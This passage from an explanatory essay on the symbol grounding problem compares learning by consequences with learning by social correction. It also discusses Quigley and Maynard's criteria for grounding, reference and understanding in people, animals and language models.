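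Harnad's theory can meet this demand because a forager can learn from hunger and injury without a teacher. The forager must already be built to avoid whatever made it ill, and a critic could object that this aversion is a built-in meaning. It seems closer to an ability, which Taddeo and Floridi allow, because the same aversion would follow a meal of rotten meat and so can't contain the category "toadstool". The learning rules for the mushrooms likewise fixed the value of a bad meal at −1 in advance, but set the weight on each feature from experience.

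With machines, an engineer has to choose what counts as a bad result, and sometimes that requires already knowing the category the machine is meant to learn. Someone who rewards an agent for touching pencils has to know what a pencil is. But an engineer can build a robot to avoid breaking things without knowing which things are brittle, and the robot could discover brittle materials that the engineer had never heard of. Cangelosi and Harnad's simulated foragers have the same problem as the pencil agent, because the program that corrected them already had the right answers.

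Hunger and injury can correct a learner's mistakes about categories such as "edible", "brittle" and "hot". They don't explain how anyone learns "uncle" or "Tuesday", because mistaking Tuesday for Wednesday has no effect on a person living alone. These categories exist because people agree to treat things in certain ways, so the consequences that matter are other people's reactions. Being corrected by other people is therefore a legitimate way to learn what these categories mean.

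Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, propose a milder rule, called authenticity, that fits these cases better. Its weak form requires that whatever connects words to meanings operate inside the system, so meaning that a user reads into a chatbot's answer does not count. Its strong form also requires that the system acquired these connections through learning or evolution. Both a child corrected by a parent and an agent that learned "pencil" from reward can meet the strong form.

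### Four different questions

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "grounding" to mean several things. Researchers can test both the ability to use a word correctly in sentences and the ability to recognise what it refers to, and either can occur without the other.

| Learner | Uses "red" well in sentences | Picks out red things by sight |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted adult | Yes | Yes |
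| Adult born blind | Yes | No |
| Pigeon trained to peck at red | No | Yes |
| Model trained only on text | Yes | No |
| Model trained on text and images | Yes | Yes, in pictures |

Quigley and Maynard break these abilities down further, drawing distinctions that a single accuracy score doesn't show. In their example, someone asks a robot to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl. Each word must keep its meaning, and the robot's interpretation of the whole request must match the speaker's. Small changes, such as dimmer light or a misheard word, should cause only small errors. A robot that has learned "left of" and "behind" should also be able to handle "the red mug behind the bowl" without having practised that sentence.

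Quigley and Maynard add a criterion about history, which asks whether success at the task shaped the system's internal states. They judge that people meet all the criteria. In their view, text-trained models match human meanings fairly well and cope with small changes in language tasks, but their internal states were not selected for success in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière would dispute this last point for models trained to be accurate. Quigley and Maynard base their judgements on argument and have not yet measured these systems, so their criteria clarify the disagreement but do not settle it.

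Referring to something is different from recognising it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could. Blind people refer to red things when they say "red", although they can't pick them out by sight. If reference can depend on other people in this way, a model's failure to recognise elms doesn't show that its word "elm" refers to nothing. The question is whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Floridi and colleagues think it doesn't, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it says. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, it doesn't need to belong if its internal states have the right history.

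Understanding is the hardest of the four to test. Harnad divides it into the ability to do everything that a person who understands can do, which T3 is meant to measure, and the feeling of understanding a sentence. He says that T3 cannot detect this feeling and that nobody can explain why a robot would need it to pass.
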